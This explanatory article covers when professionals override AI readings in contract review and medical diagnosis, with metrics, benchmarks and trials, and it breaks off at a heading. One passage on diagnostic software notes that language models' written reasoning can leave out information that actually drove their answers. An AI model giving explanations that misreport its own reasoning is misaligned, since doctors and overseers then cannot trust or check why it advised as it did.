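# Human override of AI interpretations in contract review and medical diagnosis

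## What it means to override a machine's reading

Contract-review software compares a draft agreement with the terms an organisation expects and marks clauses that look risky or unclear. Diagnostic software lists conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms and test results. In both fields the material often supports more than one reading, meaning an interpretation of a clause or a diagnosis that fits the findings. A professional can accept the software's reading or override it. Many newer products run on large language models, which are trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word and can therefore summarise a lease or discuss a case history in ordinary prose.

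### A delivery clause and a patient with chest pain

Suppose a supply contract obliges the seller to deliver "within 30 days of notice". The buyer posts a notice on Monday 1 June 2026 and the seller receives it on Thursday 4 June. The clause has four possible readings, because "days" could mean calendar days or business days, and the count could start when the buyer sends the notice or when the seller receives it. In calendar days, the deadline is 1 July if counted from sending and 4 July if counted from receipt. In business days, ignoring public holidays, it is 13 July and 16 July respectively. Goods that arrive on 8 July are a week late if the deadline is 30 calendar days from sending, but eight days early if it is 30 business days from receipt.

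Suppose a fifty-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath. Her symptoms could come from a heart attack, a blood clot in the lungs (pulmonary embolism) or inflammation of the sac around the heart (pericarditis). The software returns a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions usually ranked by likelihood, with heart attack at the top. The doctor may agree, or may think a clot is more likely because the patient got off a long flight yesterday.

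The available material doesn't single out one answer in either case, but somebody still has to act. Sometimes they can do so without choosing an answer. A seller who delivers by 1 July is on time under all four readings, while a buyer who wants to cancel for lateness is safe only after 16 July. The doctor can likewise test first for whichever condition would do the most harm if missed. So a user can accept the software's reading and still reject the action that seems to follow from it. For example, a seller might agree that the deadline is probably 16 July but still ship in June.

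### Checking a diagnosis and deciding a meaning

Later evidence usually shows whether the doctor's choice was right. Blood tests show whether heart muscle is damaged, and a scan shows whether there is a clot. But a patient may recover and go home before anyone establishes what was wrong, and for some medical questions the reference answer rests on expert opinion. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and scored the estimates against annotations that at least one expert pathologist had reportedly verified. Even there, the number of tumour cells in the tissue doesn't depend on what the experts think.

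No scan can show what "notice" means in a contract. Earlier dealings between the parties may be evidence of its meaning, but somebody still has to decide. A dispute over a petrol station and convenience store in Lake Geneva, Wisconsin, shows how much competent readers can disagree. The landlord mailed a default notice on 13 September 2002, and the tenant received it on 16 September. The tenant mailed a cheque on 15 October, and the landlord received it on 17 October. The lease gave the tenant 30 days from mailing to fix the default. The notice gave it 30 days "after service", and neither document defined service. The tenant mailed the cheque 32 days after the landlord mailed the notice, but 29 days after receiving the notice. Counted from receipt to receipt, the gap was 31 days.

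Two lower courts counted the period from mailing and upheld the eviction. In *Walters v. National Properties, LLC* (2005), Justice Prosser, writing for the majority of the state's supreme court, found the wording ambiguous. He let the tenant count from receipt because courts tend to read unclear wording against the party that drafted it. The tenant still lost, because Prosser reasoned that a period that began on receipt also had to end on receipt, and 31 days was too many. The tenant had also left other defaults uncured. Chief Justice Abrahamson dissented, calling it arbitrary to require the same measure at both ends. If a program had interpreted the period for the landlord's lawyer in 2002 as running from mailing, two courts would have agreed with that reading before the supreme court rejected it.

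Prosser also remarked that the landlord could have made the notice clear by copying the lease's words into it. A drafter who spots two meanings in a clause can rewrite it so that only one remains, a remedy that medicine lacks. Ken Adams, author of *A Manual of Style for Contract Drafting*, offers model wording. In Adams on Contract Drafting's *Ken's Notices Provision and Related Resources* (2021), a notice that arrives after 5 p.m. or on a non-business day counts as received at 9 a.m. on the next business day. Rewriting the clause works only while the other party will agree to it, which in practice mostly means before signature.

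After a contract is signed, a court may decline to supply what the parties left out. In a building contract that came before England's High Court of Justice in 2024, one paragraph used "Business Days", but another required the contractor to receive a notification of costs within four months. That period ended on a Sunday, and the notification arrived the next day, Monday 3 July 2023. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the judge held that it was late and stressed that courts interpret what parties have agreed and do not write contracts for them.

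No one can be sure that a list of readings is complete. Adams on Contract Drafting's *Ambiguity in Specifying the Time of Day* discusses a clause under which a notice had to arrive "before 2:00 p.m. on the date that is 20 Business Days after" an earlier one. A reader pointed out that the clause could allow notice at any time up to that hour, including on earlier days, or only on that day before that hour. Adams admitted that he had not thought of this. The right reading can also depend on the kind of deal. Adams writes in *Within 30 Days Prior To* that California courts take "within X days prior to" to mean at least X days prior in an option to renew a lease. Software that applied the everyday meaning to such an option would give a confident but wrong answer.

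*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" to describe what happens when a language model meets a term with several legitimate meanings and returns only one. The paper separates ambiguity, where a term has distinct meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has a blurred edge. "Within 30 days of notice" is ambiguous in this sense, while "deliver promptly" would be vague. People and institutions settle meanings all the time, and the paper accepts that a model often has to pick one to be useful. But it argues that models differ in their scale, in how readily users treat their output as final, and in lacking the reasons and appeals that come with a court's ruling. The argument is conceptual, with examples, and does not measure how often collapse occurs. It still bears on what an override can be, because a contract manager who sees only "deadline: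 1 July" may accept that date without having considered, let alone rejected, the other three.

### Adherence, switches and appropriate reliance

An override is a user's decision not to adopt the reading or action the software proposed. Researchers count users' responses to advice in several ways, and the counts can differ widely for the same person.

Adherence is the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the software's. A switch is a change from the user's own earlier answer to the software's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives both as fractions:

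- agreement fraction (adherence) = decisions that match the system ÷ all decisions
- switch fraction = decisions changed to match the system ÷ decisions in which the user at first disagreed with it

A doctor might write down a diagnosis for each of 100 patients before looking at the software's. Suppose she already agrees with the software in 80 cases and changes her answer to match it in 5 of the other 20. Her adherence is 85%, because her final answer matches the software's in 85 of the 100 cases, and her switch fraction is 25%, because she switched in 5 of the 20 cases where she first disagreed. Somebody who saw only her final answers might conclude from the 85% that she relies heavily on the software, even though she reached 80 of those 85 diagnoses on her own. Definitions of the switch fraction vary. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes it as the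 percentage of decisions in which users change their first answer, which for this doctor would be 5%.

These figures don't depend on who was right, but appropriate reliance does. It means following the software when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance, and 10 of them used a stricter pair of measures that count only disagreements in which one side was right. Relative AI reliance is how often the user switched to the right answer when the user was wrong at first and the software was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the user kept the right answer when the software was wrong. Suppose the software was right in 12 of the doctor's 20 disagreements with it, she was right in the other 8, and 4 of her 5 switches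 were to the right answer. Her relative AI reliance is 4 out of 12, or 33%, and her relative self-reliance is 7 out of 8, or 88%. She is good at resisting bad advice but rather poor at taking good advice, which the 85% figure does not show.

All of this requires a record of the first answer, which 20 of the 22 experiments collected. But people may cling to an answer they have committed to, and in much real work nobody makes an independent decision before the software's output appears, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Where no first answer exists, researchers can estimate switching from a control group. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this by measuring what proportion of people without the software disagreed with its recommendation, and how much smaller that proportion was among people with the software. If 40% of the control group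 disagreed and only 10% of the assisted group did, three-quarters of the possible change took place. This method cannot identify which individuals changed their minds. It also assigns an acceptance rate of zero to cases in which the whole control group already agreed with the software, which pulls the average down.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to commission errors, in which the user follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which the user misses a problem because the software did not point it out. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) found both among people using prescribing software, who acted on false alerts and overlooked dangerous prescriptions when no alert appeared. Override rates do not include omission errors, because there was no suggestion for the user to override. The same is true when a lawyer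 does not read a contract clause because the software did not flag it.

A common way to measure errors of commission is to count the cases in which people changed a correct first answer after receiving wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues did this with 28 pathology experts, who judged the same 20 images without the software and then, at least two weeks later, with it. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. About 7% of all assisted estimates were changes from correct to incorrect after wrong advice. Because that total includes estimates for which the software was right, the figure understates how often wrong advice led to this kind of change. However, the software may not have caused every change, since people who estimate the same image twice sometimes change their answer anyway.

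*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) describes a case much like the one above, in which a junior doctor in a busy emergency department takes a history, runs the tests and consults a newly acquired system for chest pain. The paper raises a more basic doubt about whether such a system merely advises a doctor who then decides, given how much workload and time pressure encourage automation bias.

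### Two reviewers with the same override rate

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a tool makes one suggestion per case and is wrong in 10. Reviewers A and B each override it 10 times, so both have an override rate of 10% and an adherence rate of 90%. For now, we assume that they correct every wrong suggestion they reject and make an error whenever they reject a right one.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
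|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 89 | 81 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 9 | 1 |
| Errors at the end | 2 | 18 |

Without a reviewer, there would have been 10 errors. Reviewer A removed most of them, while Reviewer B nearly doubled the total. Reviewer B rejected 9 of the 90 correct suggestions and 1 of the 10 wrong ones, exactly what we would expect from someone who rejected one in ten at random.

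Schoeffer and colleagues work out how final accuracy relates to adherence. Final accuracy is the share of right suggestions accepted plus the share of wrong suggestions rejected, both taken over all cases. For a tool that is right 90% of the time and a user who adheres 90% of the time, final accuracy can lie anywhere from 80% to 100%. The adherence rate is even less informative with a weaker tool. At 70% accuracy and 70% adherence, the range is 40% to 100%. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) had earlier given a similar example in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, with both figures at two-thirds and a range from 33.3% to 100%. A very high override rate is more informative. Anyone who overrides the 90% tool in more than 20 cases out of 100 must end up less accurate than the tool alone, because it makes only 10 errors that they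 could fix.

Final accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it can hide what the user did. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine adding two kinds of explanation to a tool that is right 70% of the time. One cuts adherence from 50% to 30% and the other raises it to 90%, yet both lift accuracy from 50% to 60%. Users in the first group have become as selective as their low adherence permits, while those in the second have simply started to accept nearly everything. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports correct and detrimental adherence separately from corrective and detrimental overriding, the four middle rows of the table above.

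The total of 2 errors assumes that Reviewer A corrects every wrong reading they recognise. Schoeffer and colleagues restrict their formulas to choices between two options, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. But the delivery clause has four readings, so a reviewer can notice that the software is wrong without knowing which reading is right. If Reviewer A recognised 9 wrong readings but picked at random among the remaining three each time, only about 3 of the 9 would come out right, and the total would be about 8 errors. The total also gives every error the same weight, although sending home a patient with a clot in the lungs is worse than ordering a scan she did not need.

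### What each kind of study can measure

To fill in a table like the one above, researchers have to know which suggestions were wrong. In an experiment they can know this because they choose the cases. In a randomised trial, they assign participants by chance to work with or without the software, or with different versions of it, so that the groups differ on average only in that respect. Many experiments use vignettes, which are written patient cases that stand in for real patients. In an equivalent experiment with contracts, someone has to decide which reading is correct, and a participant marked wrong may simply disagree with that decision.

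The share of wrong suggestions that a reviewer rejects is the most interesting number, but it is also the least certain because a good tool makes few wrong suggestions. Reviewer A rejected 9 of 10, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to nearly 100%. The method used to calculate such an interval would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. Experimenters get around the shortage of errors by including more than a working tool might make. Jakubik and colleagues, for example, made 4 of their 12 recommendations wrong. Participants who see that many errors may become more watchful than they would be at work. They are also seldom professionals. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers.

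Field records, such as hospital logs of accepted and dismissed alerts, cover decisions that professionals made under real working pressure, often in very large numbers. They usually provide little more than an override rate, because the logs do not include the user's first answer or a judgment of whether the suggestion was correct. Reviewers can judge a sample of overrides afterward, but this adds some expense and the reviewers do not always agree. Surveys record what people report about their habits and attitudes, which can include reasons that no log contains. However, Raees and Papangelis warn that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, since a user may trust a program mainly because it tends to agree with them.

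In mock-jury experiments, participants read about a professional who followed or rejected a machine's advice and got a bad result, then assign blame. Researchers can vary a single detail, such as whether the software was right, and see how the blame changes. Because participants judge someone else's decision after it has gone wrong, these experiments don't measure how often professionals override software or whether doing so helps patients and clients.

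## How contract and diagnostic software offers competing readings

Most contract-review tools propose one change to a clause and let the lawyer accept or reject it. Diagnostic software more often returns a list of possible diagnoses. A doctor therefore sees at least some of the alternatives, while a lawyer may have to think of them unaided. In both fields, the software has already settled some questions before it displays anything.

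### From a delivery clause to a redline

Suppose the supply contract that calls for delivery "within 30 days of notice" is still a draft, and the buyer's lawyer runs it through a review tool. The tool compares the draft with the buyer's playbook, a written list of the contract positions the buyer prefers or will accept. Where the two don't match, the tool proposes a redline, an edit shown as a tracked change.

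When a deal involves hundreds of contracts, somebody has to sort them before any of this can start. In The Law Society's *How solicitors are using AI tools for contract review*, Iain Murdoch of the law firm Mills & Reeve describes software that finds the date and parties in a pile of numbered scans and groups the contracts by type. Lawyers used to keep costs down by reviewing a sample, perhaps 10% of the leases, and can now potentially review them all. Murdoch also suggests automatic reminders of contract expiry dates. If a company wanted delivery reminders too, the software would have to enter one date in the calendar, even though this clause supports four dates.

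To find the relevant wording in a contract, the software can divide the text into clauses and label each one, or it can pass the whole document to a language model and ask which sentences deal with a topic such as delivery. The phrase "within 30 days of notice" concerns both delivery and notices, so a tool that labels it only as delivery may never compare it with the buyer's rules on when a notice takes effect.

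Microsoft has published instructions for reviewing contracts in Word with Copilot, its AI assistant. The lawyer uploads a playbook, and Copilot divides it into topics, each with its own rules and example clauses. The lawyer can correct the rules before starting the review. This check is useful because a playbook can be as unclear as a contract. If the buyer's playbook says only that 30-day delivery is acceptable, Copilot might produce a rule that accepts any 30-day period, whether it is measured in calendar or business days and whenever it starts.

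Each product has its own labels. Workday's *Review Documents with AI Playbooks* uses "Review Required" and "No Issues Found". In Thomson Reuters' *Use CoCounsel Drafting for contract review*, a clause can be missing, be acceptable, or have high-risk, major or minor issues. GC AI has a "Fallback" label between "Pass" and "Flag" for provisions that are acceptable under the organisation's conditions, and it separately lists provisions that the playbook doesn't cover. These labels describe how far a clause departs from the organisation's preferences, so a clause with four possible meanings can still get a "Pass" if the playbook asks only for delivery within 30 days.

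If the clause fails, the tool drafts new wording, such as "within 30 calendar days after the Buyer sends notice". It then has to insert this wording into a document that may already contain both sides' edits. The Legal Agent, a contract tool that some US users of Word received on 30 April 2026, does this partly with fixed rules. Chauhan (2026), in *Word*, explains that the tool preserves formatting and earlier tracked changes and doesn't rely on a language model to write every revision directly.

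The lawyer then accepts or rejects the edit. Workday users can also modify it first, and they can explain why if they reject it. In Copilot, accepted edits go in as tracked changes, so the lawyer can still reject them in Word. A dismissed edit never enters the document, and according to Microsoft's *Legal Agent*, a note on the tool's abilities and limits, the agent doesn't keep chat logs. If the parties later argue about when the 30 days began, the lawyer may have no way to show that they saw and rejected wording that counted from receipt.

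### One proposed fix or several meanings

The instructions from Microsoft, Workday and Thomson Reuters don't describe any screen that sets out alternative meanings of a clause. Jurisphere's *Workflow- Contract* comes closer, with an "Ambiguous Term Check" that produces a table of ambiguous clauses, the reason each is unclear, and a suggested rewording. For the delivery clause, the reason might well mention calendar days and business days, which would at least alert the lawyer to the choice between them. Bloomberg Law offers a slider that shifts the wording of a clause in favour of one party, which gives the user a range of wordings to propose but doesn't help them interpret the existing wording.

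Copilot answers typed questions about a contract, with citations that link to the passages it used, so a lawyer can also ask what else "notice" could mean. But Microsoft advises users to be specific, for instance by asking about the seller's risks in service delivery instead of "What are the risks?" Specific questions help most when the lawyer already suspects a problem. Microsoft also warns that the Legal Agent may miss relevant clauses and nuance, and that it does not adjust to the jurisdiction by default. The agent could therefore misread "within X days prior to" in the Californian lease options that Adams discusses.

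Copilot has an "Accept All" button that inserts every suggested edit, but DraftPilot, another tool that proposes redlines, deliberately has no such button. In Mondaq's *We Were Both Wrong About Legal AI. Here’s What Changed Our Minds* (2026), one of DraftPilot's creators and the chief technology officer of Axiom, a legal-services company, argue that lawyers stop scrutinising edits when accepting them is too easy. A limit on liability that suits one customer may be wrong for another, depending on the size of the deal, its urgency and the relationship between the parties. They say such a button would produce a tool that "makes mistakes quietly", because it invites lawyers not to assess these factors, which the tool can't assess itself.

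This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it doesn't give acceptance rates or error counts with and without the button. A lawyer in a hurry can still click "accept" on forty edits without reading them, and a lawyer who uses "Accept All" in Copilot can still go through the tracked changes one by one afterwards. DraftPilot's makers may be right about which happens more often, but their article doesn't compare the two.

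According to the same article, older tools returned a report of perhaps twenty pages on everything wrong with a contract, and the lawyer still had to find each clause and draft the fix. When DraftPilot's co-creator timed his lawyers with stopwatches, they took about as long with such a tool as without one. Language models can draft the fix themselves, which the article says might cut the time for a redline from two and a half hours to twenty minutes. But drafting the fix also made the lawyer choose between meanings. If a report called the delivery period unclear, the lawyer would still have to decide whether the 30 days ran from sending or from receipt. A redline already contains that decision, and the lawyer may accept it as a mere improvement in style.

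### From symptoms to a ranked list

Diagnostic software starts from findings, such as symptoms, test results and the patient's history. A clinician may type them in, or the software may read them from the patient's record. If nobody has recorded that a woman with chest pain took a long flight yesterday, the software can't consider the flight when it ranks a blood clot against a heart attack.

Early diagnostic programs relied on knowledge that people had assembled. Massachusetts General Hospital developed DXplain in the 1980s. Its editors scored each link between a finding and a disease by how often the disease produces the finding and how strongly the finding suggests the disease. The program combined the scores into a ranked list and could show which findings supported each entry. Isabel, a British system from the early 2000s, compared the doctor's free-text description of a patient with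 a library of medical texts and returned the diseases that matched best. Neither program could list a disease missing from its library.

A language model writes its candidate diagnoses as text rather than choosing them from a fixed library of diseases, so it can name any condition that its training material covered. It can also name a condition in one answer and omit it from the next. In either kind of software, a missing candidate is harder to notice than a wrong one, because the doctor has nothing on the screen to disagree with.

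The software then ranks the candidates and cuts off the list. Suppose it puts the woman's chances at 55% for a heart attack, 25% for a clot in the lungs, 12% for pericarditis and 3% for a tear in the wall of the aorta. The remaining 5% covers many other conditions, none above 1%. A screen that shows the top three leaves out the tear, which can kill within hours. The doctor can't tell from the three names whether the fourth condition stood at 3% or 11%. A list in order of harm would have put the tear at or near the top.

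Many systems attach reasons to each candidate. DXplain listed the findings that had raised the disease's score. A language model's written explanation is less closely tied to its answer. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite research in which models' written reasoning left out information that had driven their decisions. A doctor can still check such an explanation against the patient's findings, but it isn't a reliable record of why the model ranked heart attack first. Visible reasons also have some legal importance, since US regulators treat software differently if clinicians can review the basis for its advice.

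Language-model systems vary in how much of the differential diagnosis they show. Some give a signal instead of a list, such as the green, yellow or red light in a tool that Kenyan clinics have used. Bokov and colleagues also mention CLARITY and AMIE. CLARITY is a deployed system in which several language-model agents handle consultation, triage and routing patients to the right service. AMIE is a diagnostic model that a different team tested on 302 difficult published cases, both alone and as an aid to physicians.

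In a benchmark by Bokov and colleagues, a language model takes the role of each relevant specialist in turn and writes an independent opinion on the case. A simulated panel then combines the opinions into one report over several rounds of review. The researchers used 300 published cases with known diagnoses. They used physicians' ratings on 110 of these to calibrate a language model as a judge, and tested eight single-model systems on the other 190. Each system wrote a free-form and a structured report for every case, for a total of 3,040 reports. GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest on every component and needed the fewest rounds to reach agreement.

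The structured panel reports scored better overall than the main specialist's first structured opinion on all five criteria that applied to both, with the largest gains in setting priorities, sticking to the facts and reasoning coherently. But the paper also cites work in which pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. If the simulated lung specialist suspects a clot and the others think a heart attack is more likely, the final report may leave out the clot, and a doctor who reads only that report wouldn't know that one of the opinions had included it. The benchmark measures the quality of reports, not what doctors do with them, and it uses only cases that somebody eventually solved.

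Other systems hold advice back until a physician approves it. In g-AMIE, a research version of AMIE that Google described in 2025, the model interviews the patient but gives no individual medical advice. It drafts an assessment for a physician, who can edit it before deciding what to tell the patient. This keeps unchecked advice from reaching the patient, but it doesn't ensure that the physician considers more than one diagnosis, because the physician starts from the draft and may never form a separate opinion.

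Finally, the clinician enters a choice in the patient's record. Free text can preserve doubt, as in "possible pulmonary embolism, scan ordered". Records also use codes from the International Classification of Diseases, and Bokov and colleagues mention software that converts written diagnoses into those codes automatically. The classification has codes for symptoms such as chest pain, so a coder can leave the cause open. If the software enters the code for an embolism instead, the next clinician may assume the clot is confirmed. If the record keeps the doctor's diagnosis but not the list the diagnostic software showed her, nobody can later tell whether she overrode it.

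### Prediction sets

Software that cuts its list off at three shows three conditions whether its uncertainty is very low or very high. A prediction set varies in length, listing as many answers as are needed to reach a stated coverage rate, the share of cases in which the list contains the right answer.

To aim for 90% coverage, developers could take 99 past patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed and note the probability that the software gave to each patient's correct diagnosis. They sort the 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 90th as a threshold. If the threshold is 10%, the software lists every condition that it considers at least 10% likely for a new patient. The woman with chest pain gets a list of three, with heart attack at 55%, a clot at 25% and pericarditis at 12%. A patient for whom the software puts heart attack at 94% gets a list of one.

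The method works because a new patient who comes from the same population as the 99 is equally likely to take any place in the order. Adding her makes 100 places, so there is at least a 90% chance that the probability for her true diagnosis falls in the first 90, at or above the threshold. This holds even if the software's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities lower the threshold and make the lists longer. A higher coverage rate has the same effect. For 95%, the developers would use the 95th probability, and if that were 3%, the woman's list would also include the tear in the aorta.

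The coverage rate is an average over patients, so a system could reach 90% while leaving out the tear in almost every patient who has one, if such patients are rare enough. The guarantee also does not hold when a hospital's patients differ from the 99. Another approach is to let the software decline to answer when it is too uncertain, and Bokov and colleagues cite evidence that this can make diagnoses from medical text more reliable.

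A prediction set for contract clauses would need 99 past clauses with known correct meanings, but courts rule on few clauses. Developers could instead use the meanings that a firm's lawyers chose. The resulting sets would contain the firm's choice about 90% of the time. That might be useful for training junior lawyers, but a court could still choose a meaning outside the set.

### Ambiguity collapse, step by step

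These workings make it possible to test the argument about ambiguity collapse, in which a language model returns one meaning for a term that legitimately has several. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe two ways in which this narrows what a user sees. In a loss of alternatives, the other meanings don't appear. In a loss of residuals, the model forces a case into a category when it falls between categories or fits none of them, and the details that don't fit are lost. Their examples include patients with unusual symptoms to whom a model assigns ill-fitting diagnoses. They also argue that choosing a meaning often involves a judgment about what matters, which the user may mistake for a neutral fact.

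This argument applies well to summaries and extracted dates. A summary that repeats the words "within 30 days of notice" keeps the ambiguity, but one that says "within 30 days of receiving notice" removes two of the four possible deadlines. A calendar entry removes three. A paralegal filling in the same calendar by hand would also have to pick a date, so the problem is partly that the field accepts only one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues recognise that the setting can force a model to be decisive, citing a US tax-guidance tool whose yes-or-no questions pushed unusual cases into ready-made templates. But a language model can make the same choice across thousands of contracts before anyone notices.

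Different choices can also cause trouble. If the buyer's software enters 1 July and the seller's enters 16 July, each side may believe the date is settled. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn about this kind of miscommunication, in which people use the same term without realising that their software has interpreted it differently.

The argument applies less neatly to a playbook review, because the lawyers who wrote the playbook have already decided what matters to the organisation, at least on the points it covers. A redline removes ambiguity deliberately and openly, so the other party can object. Redlining is still risky when the parties have left a term vague because they couldn't agree on a more exact one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that diplomats draft open clauses for this reason. A buyer and seller may have settled on "reasonable efforts" after a long argument, and a tool that tightens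 the phrase could restart it.

A differential diagnosis preserves alternatives by design, so the main risks are that the correct diagnosis falls below the list's cut-off or was never a candidate. A ranked list of single diseases also has no obvious place for two conditions occurring together or for a condition that nobody has yet described.

A few court cases show what happens when somebody asks a model directly what a legal term means. In a US insurance dispute, the outcome seemed to depend on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the model answered the trampoline question with an unqualified yes, or the opposite under other prompts, and gave a tidy explanation. They object that a judge would normally compare the rival definitions and give reasons that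 a higher court could review.

In *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, Corbo (2026) describes a similar test with the word "toboggan". Merriam-Webster's dictionary lists three senses: a sled, a sharp decline and, in some regions, a stocking cap. ChatGPT gave only the sled. The judge had asked for the ordinary meaning, which for most English speakers is the sled, so this is weaker evidence of collapse than it looks. The omission would matter in a contract between two hat makers in a region where people call the cap a toboggan. Corbo points out that models can use context to choose between senses of a word, but the user has to supply that context.

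Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that software could show several interpretations side by side, with a short reason for each, or let users switch between a best guess and a list of alternatives. They also describe a content moderation method in which a model judges the same post under several paraphrases of one policy, and the system sends the case to a person if the verdicts differ. A contract tool could similarly calculate a delivery deadline ten times from differently worded questions and alert the lawyer if the dates disagree. But ten identical answers wouldn't show that the clause has only one meaning, because the model might consistently favour one reading.

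### Benchmarks on contradictions and risky clauses

A tool can only offer competing meanings if it notices that a clause is unclear. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models find flaws planted by another model. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to create more than 7,500 altered contracts. The alterations introduced ambiguity, removed necessary terms, misused defined terms, damaged the structure or created inconsistencies. Some made a contract contradict itself, and others put it in conflict with the law.

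In the simplest task, four models answered yes or no to whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The table gives their results for ambiguities that created a conflict within the contract, tested on commercial agreements from CUAD, a public collection. Precision is the share of flagged contracts that had a planted flaw. Recall is the share of contracts with a planted flaw that the model flagged.

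| Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.0% | 51.3% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6% | 80.2% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.8% | 91.9% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.2% | 71.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had high recall, but its three figures together imply that it also flagged about 95% of the contracts without a planted flaw, so a lawyer would learn almost nothing from its warnings. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate than a coin toss, which would have been right about 50% of the time because about half of the contracts had a flaw.

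The test may be somewhat unfair to the models, because the unaltered contracts were real documents that could contain ambiguities of their own, and a model that flagged one would lose marks. For example, "within 30 days of notice" would count as clean unless the researchers' software had inserted it. Three language-processing researchers checked a quarter of the dataset and accepted 98.6% of the planted flaws as meaningful. Only one legal expert took part, to confirm that the categories were realistic.

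Roy Choudhury and colleagues also asked the models to quote each flawed passage, explain the problem and, where relevant, name the law it broke. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the explanations out of five, so Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded its own explanations. Clarity scores averaged around 4, but average completeness scores ranged from 1.4 to 2.6. Even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. When the prompt included a worked example, the models missed fewer flaws but raised more false alarms.

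*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on the more routine task of finding the passages that answer questions about 41 types of clause, such as when a contract takes effect or how it renews. The test used 4,128 contract-question pairs from 102 contracts, and for about 70% of them the correct response was "no related clause". For the rest, an answer counted as correct only if it covered the whole passage that trained law students had marked under lawyers' supervision.

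The main score, F1, combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.644 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.641, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.523 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.497. The best open-source model, a version of Qwen3 8B, scored 0.540. Liu and colleagues also measured how often a model returned "no related clause" when there was one. A lawyer who trusts that result makes an error of omission. The rate was 7.1% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 30.6% for a compressed version of Qwen3 8B that needs less computing power. The weaker results matter in practice because law firms may prefer to run a small open-source model on their own machines to keep clients' documents confidential.

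The newest models in either benchmark date from around the middle of 2025, and CLAUSE used mostly small or inexpensive ones, so current models may do much better. Neither benchmark tested a commercial product set up with a playbook and used by a lawyer. Better scores on ContractEval also would not show that a model can recognise competing meanings. A model that copied out "within 30 days of notice" in full would get full marks for finding the delivery period, even if it could not tell that the words allow four different deadlines.

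## Experiments on whether doctors reject wrong advice and accept right advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers from Lahore asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases and offered them recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the other doctors. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others.

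### ChatGPT's advice with planted errors

All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They had 75 minutes for the six cases and could also use conventional references. They didn't have to look at the recommendations, but about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, describes the planted errors as subtle but says a trained doctor could identify them.

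Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor belonged to. The researchers set out the marking scheme in advance in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). Doctors earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top choice and sensible next steps. The 73.3% is therefore a score for reasoning, not the share of patients the doctors diagnosed correctly. The top-choice figure is closer to that share.

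The preprint reports a difference in reasoning scores of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The researchers had planned for 25 doctors per group, enough to detect a difference of 8 points. They ended up with 22 per group, but the effect was large enough to detect even in this small trial. A bigger concern is that only three cases contained errors, so the result might depend on how easy those particular errors were to spot.

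These averages cover all six cases, which dilutes the effect of the errors. If the doctors with flawed advice matched the other group's 90.5% on the three cases without errors, they put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the three flawed cases, which gives their overall average of roughly 76%. Some of them never opened the recommendations. If the errors had no effect on those doctors, those who did open them got the flawed cases right only about half the time. This rough arithmetic suggests that trained doctors recovered from many of the planted errors but missed many others.

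The trial doesn't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had received it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested warnings as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Other trials have varied the format of the advice and whether the doctor or the software answers first.

### Mammograms and biased models

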